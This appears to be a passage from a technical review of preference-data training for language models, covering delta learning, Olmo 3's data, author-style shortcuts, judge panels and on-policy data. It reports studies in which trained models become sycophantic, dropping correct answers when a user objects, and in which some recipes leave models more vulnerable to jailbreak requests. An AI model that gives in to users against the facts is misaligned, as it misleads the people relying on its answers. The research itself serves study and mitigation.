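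In this setting, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of that angle, so $\alpha = 1$ for a perfect model and $\alpha = 0$ for one that guesses at random. A model with 80% accuracy is 36 degrees from $\theta^*$, which gives $\alpha \approx 0.81$.

Two teachers label every input. Training raises the log-probability of the label from the stronger teacher, $\theta_c$, and lowers that of the label from the weaker one, $\theta_r$. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. When they disagree, the student's weights move, and on average they move in the direction

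$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. That is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, however poor both are. The rest of $v$ is noise from the teachers' mistakes. The student, with cosine $\alpha_0$, starts to improve if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle$$

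Here $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's weights (scaled to length one) and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and $\langle e_0, e_v\rangle$ measures how much they point in the same direction. The right-hand side is large only if the teachers' noise reinforces mistakes the student already makes. In many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so this rarely happens. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help.

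The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it can be tiny. In this example the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. If all the models' errors are perpendicular to one another, stopping at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%. Training forever would lower it to about 57%, because the student's weights would end up pointing along $v$, which is mostly noise. The proof explains how the direction can be right and why training has to stop early, but it doesn't explain a six-point gain in a language model. The proof also assumes the teachers are drawn at random from all those with a given accuracy, whereas real language models learn from overlapping text, so their mistakes may well overlap too.

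### How Olmo 3 uses the method

The Allen Institute for AI adopted the method for its next family of open models, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering. For 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B in its reasoning mode wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Few open reasoning models existed, so the developers could not easily collect varied responses for a judge to score. They removed faulty responses only from the chosen side because they thought a bad rejected response might make the contrast more useful.

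On ten benchmarks, a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 after supervised training. Further training to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses lowered this to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Unlike in Geng and colleagues' setup, Qwen3 32B was much stronger than the student, averaging 83.2. Imitating it still lowered the student's average, perhaps because the student had already trained on better examples. DPO raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 58.8 to 66.3, but lowered the IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2.

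The gain from DPO remained after reinforcement learning. In single runs, reinforcement learning raised the supervised model's score from 70.1 to 71.9 and that of the version with DPO from 72.7 to 74.1.

For the Instruct models, which answer without written reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues combined pairs from the same two Qwen models with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. They first built the judged pairs with an UltraFeedback-style pipeline that used newer response models and a better judge, but the resulting data did no better than OLMo 2's older data. They suspected that the newer models were all so good that the two responses in a pair differed little in quality. They widened the gap by making sure every prompt had responses from weak models and by always rejecting the lowest-scoring response.

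| Preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (a development version after supervised training) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's preference data | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs from newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 pairs and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

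The unjudged pairs did about as well as the best judged ones, and the combination beat both. About two thirds of the combination's lead over the Qwen pairs alone comes from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. Without that benchmark, the lead is about one point, so the evidence that the two kinds of data complement each other is weaker than the averages suggest.

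The final dataset has about 260,000 prompts, including 10,000 multi-turn conversations in which the two responses differ only in the last turn. In some of these conversations, GPT-4o wrote the chosen last turn and GPT-3.5 wrote the rejected one. Larger models tend to write longer responses, so in the chat data the developers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. Scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and on a set of logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, which fits the theory that training for too long can hurt performance.

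### How good the chosen response must be

To find out what makes a pair useful, Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored samples of the responses on a scale of 1 to 5. The student model improved more as the average gap between the paired models' scores grew to about 0.55 points, but wider gaps brought no further improvement.

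The quality of the chosen response mattered mainly when it was low. When the 1.5B model wrote the chosen response, the student gained less than the size of the gap would predict, probably because that teacher was far weaker than the student. Once the teacher was about as good as the student, using a better teacher added little.

The student got worse when the chosen response came from the 72B model and the rejected one from the 32B or 14B model. During training, it became less likely to write either response. Geng and colleagues suggest that this harms the student when both responses are much better than its own, because DPO then suppresses good behaviour. A strong rejected response may therefore be a bigger problem than a weak chosen one.

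Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found a different pattern in reasoning models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics problems. The same 3-billion-parameter model always wrote the rejected responses, while they used stronger and stronger models to write the chosen ones. As the stronger model improved, mathematics scores barely changed, but science and code scores kept rising. A gap between the two models that is wide enough for the training subject may therefore still be too narrow for other subjects.

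### When the smaller model answers better

Model size is an imperfect label for preference. When GPT-4o re-judged the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, it preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time. However, the student trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, against 63.4 for the one trained on labels based on model size. The relabelled data made the student's responses longer, which probably explains the lower score, since AlpacaEval 2 penalises length.

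Scattered errors like these do limited harm because they shrink the average gap without reversing it. Consistent errors across a whole subject do more harm. Qwen 2.5 3B resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, less well than the 1.5B model does (57.6 against 71.1 on three tests). Training on pairs of their responses lowered the student's score on these tests from 90.1 to 74.7. Tülu 3's original data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts are probably partly responsible. But the size rule had most likely marked the wrong teacher as better at resisting jailbreaks.

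A stronger model's higher average score does not guarantee a useful gap between the paired responses either. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports on seven such pairings for search and reasoning tasks, and the larger teacher was correct more often in all of them. Yet training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7B search model's responses over those of a 3B model from the same family lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions. Both answers were wrong in most of the pairs, so correctness alone was not enough to tell which response was better.

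The student may be learning from something other than correctness. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues took all their responses from a single model and sorted the pairs by whether each answer was right. Training raised the student's mathematics score from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0 for every combination, including pairs in which a wrong answer was preferred to a right one. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Some of the gain may also come from DPO training regardless of the labels, although reversed pairs did hurt performance in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

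### Whether one pair of teachers is enough

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to this approach. The researchers took the judged, many-model preference data behind OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model and replaced every response, using Qwen3 4B for the preferred responses and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones. The judged data improved all six students they tested. The fixed pair made three of them worse, and the other three barely changed or gained much less than they had from the judged data. On OLMo 2's own 1B model, the judged data added 4.8 points, while fixed pairs from several model families lowered the score by 0.1 points on average.

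Their explanation is the risk that UltraFeedback's pool was designed to limit, that a student learns to recognise the writer. Suppose the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only that feature, and guesses when it doesn't separate the two responses, can pick out the chosen one with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

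Suppose the larger model's response is always labeled as preferred. If that model uses headings in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, a classifier that sees only whether each response has headings can pick the preferred one 75% of the time, guessing when both or neither has them. Adding prompts doesn't lower this accuracy, because the same two models write every pair. In a mixed pool of models, one that often uses headings will sometimes write the rejected response, so headings predict the label less well.

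It is not clear why Curci and colleagues saw failures where Geng and colleagues matched judged data. Length may partly explain the difference, since the chosen response was the longer one in 82% of Curci and colleagues' Qwen3 pairs, whereas Geng and colleagues' best pair had slightly shorter chosen responses on average. But the pairs from OLMo 2 models also did poorly, despite almost no difference in length between chosen and rejected responses. Small student models don't explain the failures either, since some of the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

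Adding teachers recovered some of the lost performance without using a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always preferred the response from the higher tier. Three of four students did better with this data than with data from a single pair of models. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, gained 2.0 points on average instead of 0.8. Judged data still gave much better results.

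Learning to recognise which model wrote a response should be an even bigger problem for a reward model, which has to rank responses from models it has never seen. This may be why the fixed Qwen3 pair in Melikidze and colleagues' comparison did well with DPO but badly in reward model training. Its lead under DPO depended on AlpacaEval 2, and on the other three benchmarks it gained 7.7 points on average, slightly less than DRTS did.

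## What a model learns when the two responses come from different models

Curci and colleagues suspected that a student trained on fixed pairs of teachers learns to recognise the writer instead of what makes a response better. The same problem could affect any dataset in which the author predicts the label. A common example is data that pairs a stronger model's response, labelled as chosen, with the student's own, labelled as rejected.

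### What the labels reward

Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one, with probabilities $p_C(y\mid x)$ and $p_R(y\mid x)$. The reward that best explains such labels, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}$$

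This follows from Bayes' rule. Given two responses, one by each model, the odds that $C$ wrote the first are $p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)$ to $p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)$, which is exactly what Bradley-Terry predicts from this reward. A response scores well if $C$ is much likelier than $R$ to have written it, however good or bad it is. Putting the reward into the earlier formula for the best policy gives, up to rescaling,

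$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In an artificial example, responses differ only in whether they contain an emoji. The reference model uses one 20% of the time, $R$ 40% and $C$ 60%. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy uses an emoji 36% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the exponent is 10 and the best policy uses one 99.9% of the time. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula shows how a student can end up with more of a trait than either teacher.

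If $\beta = 1$ and $R$ is the reference model, their probabilities cancel and the best policy is a copy of $C$. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses this case to argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. In this case, training a student to prefer a stronger model's responses over its own would be an indirect way of training it to imitate the stronger model.

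### The safety results in *More is Less*

Wang and colleagues tested that recipe against several others on six students of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They gave each student supervised training on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then DPO on pairs for 10,000 prompts. The prompts came from UltraFeedback in one set of runs and from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, in the other.

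Each student's average score over five general-ability benchmarks varied by at most two points across recipes. These benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, which a short DPO run may hardly affect. Some individual benchmark scores varied more than the averages. One Mistral model scored 50 on TruthfulQA when trained with GPT-4o's responses as chosen and 39 when trained on its own responses. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it scored 37 with GPT-4o's responses and 43 with its own.

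To test safety, Wang and colleagues gave each trained student 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5, the most harmful rating, counted as a successful attack.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Who decides which is better | Successful attacks, average of six students | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's best | Student's worst | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |
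| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| SafeRLHF's original | SafeRLHF's original | People | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from the six student models | Worst from the six | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's | Student's | Nobody | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's | Student's | Nobody | 55% | 33–69% |
| SafeRLHF's original | Student's | Nobody | 57% | 31–69% |

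With only 100 requests, a single student's rate could easily be off by ten points. The pattern is still hard to dismiss, because self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for all six students, and the three recipes in the bottom rows gave the three highest. Prompts from a second safety dataset produced a similar pattern.

The gap between 14% and 55% overstates the effect of authorship, though, because the labelling changed too. In the bottom three rows, nobody checked that the student's response was the less safe one. The top two rows give the fairest comparison because a reward model picked the best and worst responses in both, and the gap between them is eight points. Enlarging the pool from six models to eleven lowered the average attack rate, which doesn't fit the paper's title very well.

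In the table, SafeRLHF's chosen responses led to a 26% attack rate when paired with the dataset's own rejected responses and 57% when paired with the student's responses. The chosen responses alone therefore can't explain the higher rate.

The results don't include attack rates from before DPO, so it isn't clear whether the worst recipes made the students less safe or just failed to make them safer. A cruder measure, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, reverses the order of the top two rows, with attack rates of 54% for self-generated pairs and 36% for the pool of eleven. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better guide, since a model can refuse without using a stock phrase.

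### Evidence that the policy takes a shortcut

When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the student wrote the rejected ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps. With self-generated pairs, it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. DPO scales each pair's update by the probability that the policy still gives to the wrong order. That probability starts at 0.5 and drops to about 0.007 once the scaled difference between the two log ratios reaches 5, which leaves the pair with roughly one seventy-fifth of its original influence. A policy that can already recognise GPT-4o's responses therefore learns little more from the pairs, including about safety.

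Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the student's with almost no overlap, but often confused the chosen and rejected responses when one model had written both. Across all the students and recipes, attack rates were lowest when the classifier did moderately well. Pairs that are very easy to tell apart seem to teach style, while the hardest ones may differ too little in safety or have inconsistent labels.

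Curci and colleagues found similar signs in fixed pairs of teachers. During training, the implicit reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one about 27% more often with fixed pairs than with judged data, yet the students improved less on benchmarks. For school mathematics problems, they also gave a classifier 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs, but not length. The classifier ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of OLMo 2 models and 100% of the time for a second pair selected as an extreme case. Guessing would give 50%.

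None of this proves that the shortcut caused the poor results. Pairs that are easy to separate also tend to have unchecked labels, and neither group managed to remove the models' writing styles from the responses and show that performance recovered.

### Sycophancy from neutral data

Blank and colleagues found a case in which a trait spread even though it was almost absent from the text of the training data. They studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer because the user objects. The test had 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, and 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim that an expert disagrees.

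Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model gave in 12.5% of the time after supervised training, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. About half of its DPO data consists of pairs in which Qwen3 32B's response is marked as better than Qwen3 0.6B's without a judge comparing them. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest. The rate was 38.1% after training on the Qwen pairs alone and 21.1% after training on the judged pairs alone. Swapping the labels on the Qwen pairs cut the rate to 0.6%, but that model also lost about a third of its accuracy on the underlying knowledge test.

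Taken at face value, the 260,000 pairs discourage sycophancy, and almost none appear to teach a model to give in to the user. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of those. A language-model judge classified about 6% of chosen responses, and about 6% of rejected ones, as agreeing with a view the user had expressed. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

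However, one teacher, Qwen3 32B, gave in 13.6% of the time, and the other, Qwen3 0.6B, only 0.6%. The student trained on their pairs gave in far more often than either teacher, which the formula with the exponent $1/\beta$ allows. Blank and colleagues trained students on other pairs of teachers from three model families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$).

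Some pairs fit this explanation better than others. In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and students trained to prefer its responses gave in more often than those trained to prefer the larger model's (17.9% against 11.9%). This suggests that the teachers' sycophancy matters, not only their size. But Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, and training a student to prefer the 14B model's responses still raised the student's rate to 24.5%. Some of the effect may come from preferring the more capable model, regardless of how sycophantic that model is.

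The trait is also hard to filter out. Removing the 60,000 pairs that best matched the change in the model's internal activations made little difference. Training on 75,000 randomly chosen Qwen pairs produced nearly the full effect. Six other methods of training on preferred and dispreferred responses led to rates of 32% to 45%, compared with 21.3% for imitating the chosen responses.

The increase depends on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. In a second test, training Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model with the same two Qwen teachers made it give in more often to plain objections (from 11.4% to 27.0%) but less often when the user named a wrong answer (from 71.4% to 59.7%). A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may have become less confident rather than more eager to please.

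Other traits seem to spread the same way. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's preference pairs contain almost no brand names, but DPO still changes which products the model picks. Asked to choose a sauce, the 7-billion-parameter model picked pesto 27% of the time after supervised training and 67% after DPO.

### Whether a model should learn from its own responses

One way to avoid all this is to use only on-policy data, in which the student writes both responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a further, theoretical reason to do so, warning that fixed data from other models can leave the policy training on text unlike its own. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, tested this effect by taking both responses from another model, so that differences in authorship could not reveal the label. EuroLLM-9B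 improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses. With responses from aya-3B, a smaller model, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or negative. The paper attributes this to who wrote the data and not to its quality, but aya-3B is also a weaker writer, so the test can't really separate the two.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that whether a student learns best from its own responses depends on how far its training has already come. They trained several students on either UltraFeedback's responses or the students' own, and used the preference model PairRM to label both. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

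| Student | Before DPO | After UltraFeedback's responses | After its own responses | How often its own responses beat UltraFeedback's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B (supervised version) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |

Sun and colleagues describe an early stage in which a student model needs varied responses, because it rarely produces good ones itself, and a later stage in which it needs good responses more than varied ones. Zephyr moved from the first stage to the second after one round of training on UltraFeedback's responses. A second round on its own responses then raised its win rate from 20.8% to 33.3%, while a second round on UltraFeedback's raised it only to 23.8%.

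The test for which stage a student is in compares two of its responses to each prompt with two from the pool. If the student's responses win more than half the comparisons, the rule is to train it on its own responses. The rule failed once, when Zephyr had already trained on its own responses. Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons, but training on the pool's data still helped it more.

A control experiment suggests that using on-policy responses is only part of the explanation. Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In a first round of training, these responses helped about as much as Zephyr's own. In a second round, they raised the length-adjusted win rate to 29.3, compared with 23.8 for UltraFeedback's responses and 33.3 for Zephyr's own. Without the length adjustment, Llama's responses and Zephyr's own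 did equally well.

### Separating the author from the label

In Wang and colleagues' worst recipes, the label depended on which model wrote the response, whereas Sun and colleagues used PairRM to label each pair individually. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) tested how much this difference matters. They paired responses from Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B and labelled the same pairs in two ways, once with a reward model and once by always choosing Gemma, the stronger model. The reward model preferred Mistral's response in about 30% of the pairs. The scores are again length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

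| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Both from the student, reward model labels | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Both from Gemma, reward model labels | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Both from Mistral, reward model labels | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| One from each, reward model labels | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| The same pairs, Gemma always chosen | 13.3 | 10.3 |

Labelling responses by which model wrote them halved the Llama 3.2 model's win rate, leaving it lower than before training. Gemma's responses contained more emojis than Mistral's, and the student's use of emojis also increased. However, Llama 2 lost less than a point, and the Llama 3.2 model did slightly better with these labels on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. The comparison also favoured pairs written by a single model, because the reward model picked the best and worst of five responses for those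 pairs, whereas the mixed pairs had one response from each model.

The findings conflict less than they first appear to. Responses from other models can help a student whose own are worse, provided that something other than authorship decides the label. Even with such labels, the eight-point difference in attack rates between self-generated pairs and the pool of eleven suggests that mixed authorship makes the student somewhat less safe. Sun and colleagues and Huang and Goyal didn't test safety. The missing experiment would label Wang and colleagues' pairs of GPT-4o and student responses once by author and once by a safety judge, then compare the resulting attack rates.

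### Remedies

Matching the style of the two responses has not worked so far. Wang and colleagues tried it on a recipe that pairs SafeRLHF's chosen responses with the student's own and had a 51% attack rate. The rate was 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 requests, none of these rates is clearly different from the original 51%.

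One reason may be that two models differ in many ways at once. Curci and colleagues also show that a feature balanced across a whole dataset can still predict the preference label within each subject. Suppose the model that wrote the chosen responses uses headings 40 percentage points more often than the other model on mathematics prompts and 40 points less often on coding prompts. With equal numbers of mathematics and coding prompts, the overall difference is zero. But a policy can distinguish mathematics from code, and within each subject headings alone predict the label 70% of the time.

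Having one model rewrite the other's response is more promising. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, had Llama 3 8B Instruct write the rejected response and GPT-4 Turbo improve it, with as few changes as possible, to produce the chosen one. In one example, the revision corrects a count of Paris restaurants from two to three and keeps most of the rest. The two versions shared 43% of their tokens on average, compared with 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote a response from scratch. This dataset gave the best results of the four they compared. Training Llama on it with a modified objective raised its score on the MixEval-Hard benchmark by 7.65%, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. But the chosen response always contains GPT-4 Turbo's edits, so a policy could learn to recognise those edits instead of what makes a response better.

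Huang and Goyal select better pairs from existing responses. They score each pair by dividing a measure of the reward gap by the distance between the two texts, and keep the pair with the highest score. The distance combines the number of token edits with the difference in the student's log-probabilities. On the mixed Gemma and Mistral data, this raised win rates from 14.1 to 16.8 for Llama 2 and from 20.0 to 24.5 for Llama 3.2. Some of that gain comes from having five responses per model to choose from instead of one. The method made almost no difference for pairs that Llama 2 wrote itself.

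To limit sycophancy, Blank and colleagues suggest using chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. In practice, this means having a judge pick from a large pool. Tülu 3's original data was made roughly this way, and its DPO stage lowered the sycophancy rate for plain objections from 11.4% to 7.0%. However, developers can match teachers only on traits they think to measure, and the judge has its own preferences. GPT-4o judged Tülu 3's data, and *How Language Models Learn Taste* found that DPO moved the model's choices about 8 points towards GPT-4o's when GPT-4o and Tülu's base model had different favourite brands.

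## Labelling preferences with a panel of models

Combining judgments from several models, preferably from different developers, can reduce the influence of a single judge's preferences, such as GPT-4o's in Tülu 3's data. How well this works depends mostly on the judges, but also on the rule for combining their judgments.

### Turning several verdicts into one label

Suppose three judges score two responses to the same prompt from 1 to 10.

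| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Judge 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Judge 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Average | 6.0 | 7.3 |

A wins the majority vote two to one, but B has the higher average score, so the two rules would train a policy in opposite directions on this pair.

Which rule is better depends on why Judge 3's gap is so large. If Judge 3 detected an invented fact that the others missed, the average is better because it gives a strong preference more weight. If Judge 3 just uses more of the scale, the average gives it undue influence. Rescaling each judge's scores by their usual spread can correct for this. If Judge 3's scores normally spread three times as widely as the others', rescaling shrinks its six-point gap to two points and the averages tie.

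A stricter rule is to require unanimity. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) does this for database queries written by models, accepting a query only if every judge approves it. For preference data, this rule would discard the pair above. A milder option is to keep the disagreement in the label by recording a two-thirds preference for A, much as Constitutional AI recorded 70–30 preferences.

Judges can also contradict themselves when asked the same question twice. Repeated sampling means asking each judge several times, taking its most common answer, and then merging those answers across judges. Pooling all the answers at once can give a different result. If each judge answers five times, Judges 1 and 2 might each choose A three times and B twice, while Judge 3 chooses B every time. Merging the judges' majority answers then gives A, two to one, while counting all fifteen answers together gives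 B, nine to six. Repeated sampling reduces the random noise in each judge's answers but not the judge's bias.

In the last method, another model, the aggregator, reads the judges' written assessments and gives a final verdict. An aggregator can side with a lone judge that has found a real error, which a vote can't do. But it is a single judge, so its biases affect every label. The next section covers statistical methods such as Dawid-Skene, which weights judges by their estimated reliability.

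### Two early tests

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) tested a Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL) made of three fairly small models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For questions with a reference answer, each judge marked a response as correct or incorrect, and the majority decided. For open-ended chat, each judge gave a score from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores because three scores on that scale often have no clear majority.

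They measured agreement with human annotators by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two raters agree 90% of the time and would agree 60% of the time by chance, their kappa is 0.75.

| Kappa with human annotators | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
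|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4, but so did its best member, and the panel was either only slightly better than that member or worse. GPT-4 also did poorly partly because of the prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

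The evidence for the panel is stronger on chat. Verga and colleagues had the judges rank a set of models and compared the results with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of responses. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order) was 0.78 for the panel, 0.73 for its best member and 0.67 for GPT-4. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while users ranked it fourth. On questions that require several steps, the panel's errors in estimating accuracy also varied less from model to model, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

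PoLL was used only to evaluate models. Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, studied panels as a way to make preference data. They took six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, and tested every panel of two to six members, 57 in all, against human verdicts on three datasets. They also tried a debate in which three judges, given the roles of psychologist, critic and member of the public, discussed the scores before voting.

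| Kappa with human verdicts | FairEval | PandaLM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.327 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| Best single judge | 0.389 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| Best of 57 panels | 0.428 | 0.673 | 0.429 |
| Best debate | 0.404 | 0.654 | 0.402 |

The best panel beats the best single judge on two of the three datasets, but it is a different panel each time, and the researchers identified it only after seeing the results. With 57 panels tried, at least one would probably beat the best of six judges by luck. The winner on MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B with GPT-4o, scored only 0.273 on FairEval, lower than GPT-4o alone.

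FairEval shows how a panel might help. Its 80 examples all compare GPT-3.5 with Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o matched the human verdict in 92% of cases where people preferred Vicuna but only 59% of cases where they preferred GPT-3.5. The larger Gemma 2 model matched it at almost equal rates, 80% and 78%, and was in all three of the best panels on this dataset. Adding a judge that didn't share the other judges' bias probably helped more than simply adding more judges.

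They also found that GPT-4o's kappa on a fourth dataset rose from 0.249 when it scored each response in a separate conversation to 0.382 when it scored both in the same conversation, using the same ten-point scale. Judges seem to apply their scale inconsistently from one conversation to the next, so a panel's average of scores given separately can contain a lot of avoidable noise.

Arif and colleagues used GPT-4o alone, rather than a panel, to label their own dataset. Llama 3.1 8B wrote three successive versions of each response, with Gemma 2 9B suggesting improvements, and GPT-4o picked the best one. They chose GPT-4o because its agreement with people was more consistent across datasets, it cost less than a panel, and it had written none of the responses. They didn't train a model on the data, so their study can't show whether better agreement with people leads to a better policy.

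### Mixture of Agents Alignment

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained on a panel's labels in *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMS*. Their method, Mixture of Agents Alignment, uses several open models, first to write examples and then to judge responses.

In the first stage, four models, each with at least 27 billion parameters, answer the same prompt. A fifth model, Qwen1.5 110B, combines their answers into one. The student, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or Gemma 2 9B, then trains to imitate the combined answers to about 66,000 prompts.

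The second stage makes preference pairs from the student's own responses:

1. The student writes five responses to each of 6,000 UltraFeedback prompts, which gives ten possible pairs per prompt.
2. For each pair, a model selects the relevant criteria from a fixed list. For a request to build a bomb, it should select safety and leave out helpfulness.
3. Three judges (Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B) write assessments of the pair, and Qwen2 72B, now as aggregator, reads them and gives a verdict.
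4. The panel repeats this with the two responses in the opposite order, to offset any preference for the first or second position.
5. The verdicts produce a ranking of the five responses. The top one becomes the chosen response and the bottom one the rejected response, and the student trains on the pair with DPO.

The next table shows the stages separately. Scores are win rates against GPT-4 models, as decided by a GPT-4 judge, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for length.

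| Student and benchmark | Before | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 22.3 | 43.8 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 19.5 | 40.8 | 48.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval 2 | 47.4 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Arena-Hard | 42.0 | 47.6 | 55.6 |

Most of Llama's improvement came from imitation, before the panel had judged anything. For Gemma, DPO contributed more. Llama's starting scores are uncertain, because Wang and colleagues elsewhere report 26.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 28.0 on Arena-Hard for the untrained model. With those figures, imitation added 12.8 points on Arena-Hard instead of 21.3.

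The improvement is also mainly in chat. Llama's score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 66.7 to 57.9 after imitation and to 53.5 after DPO, although its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 22.7 to 34.3.

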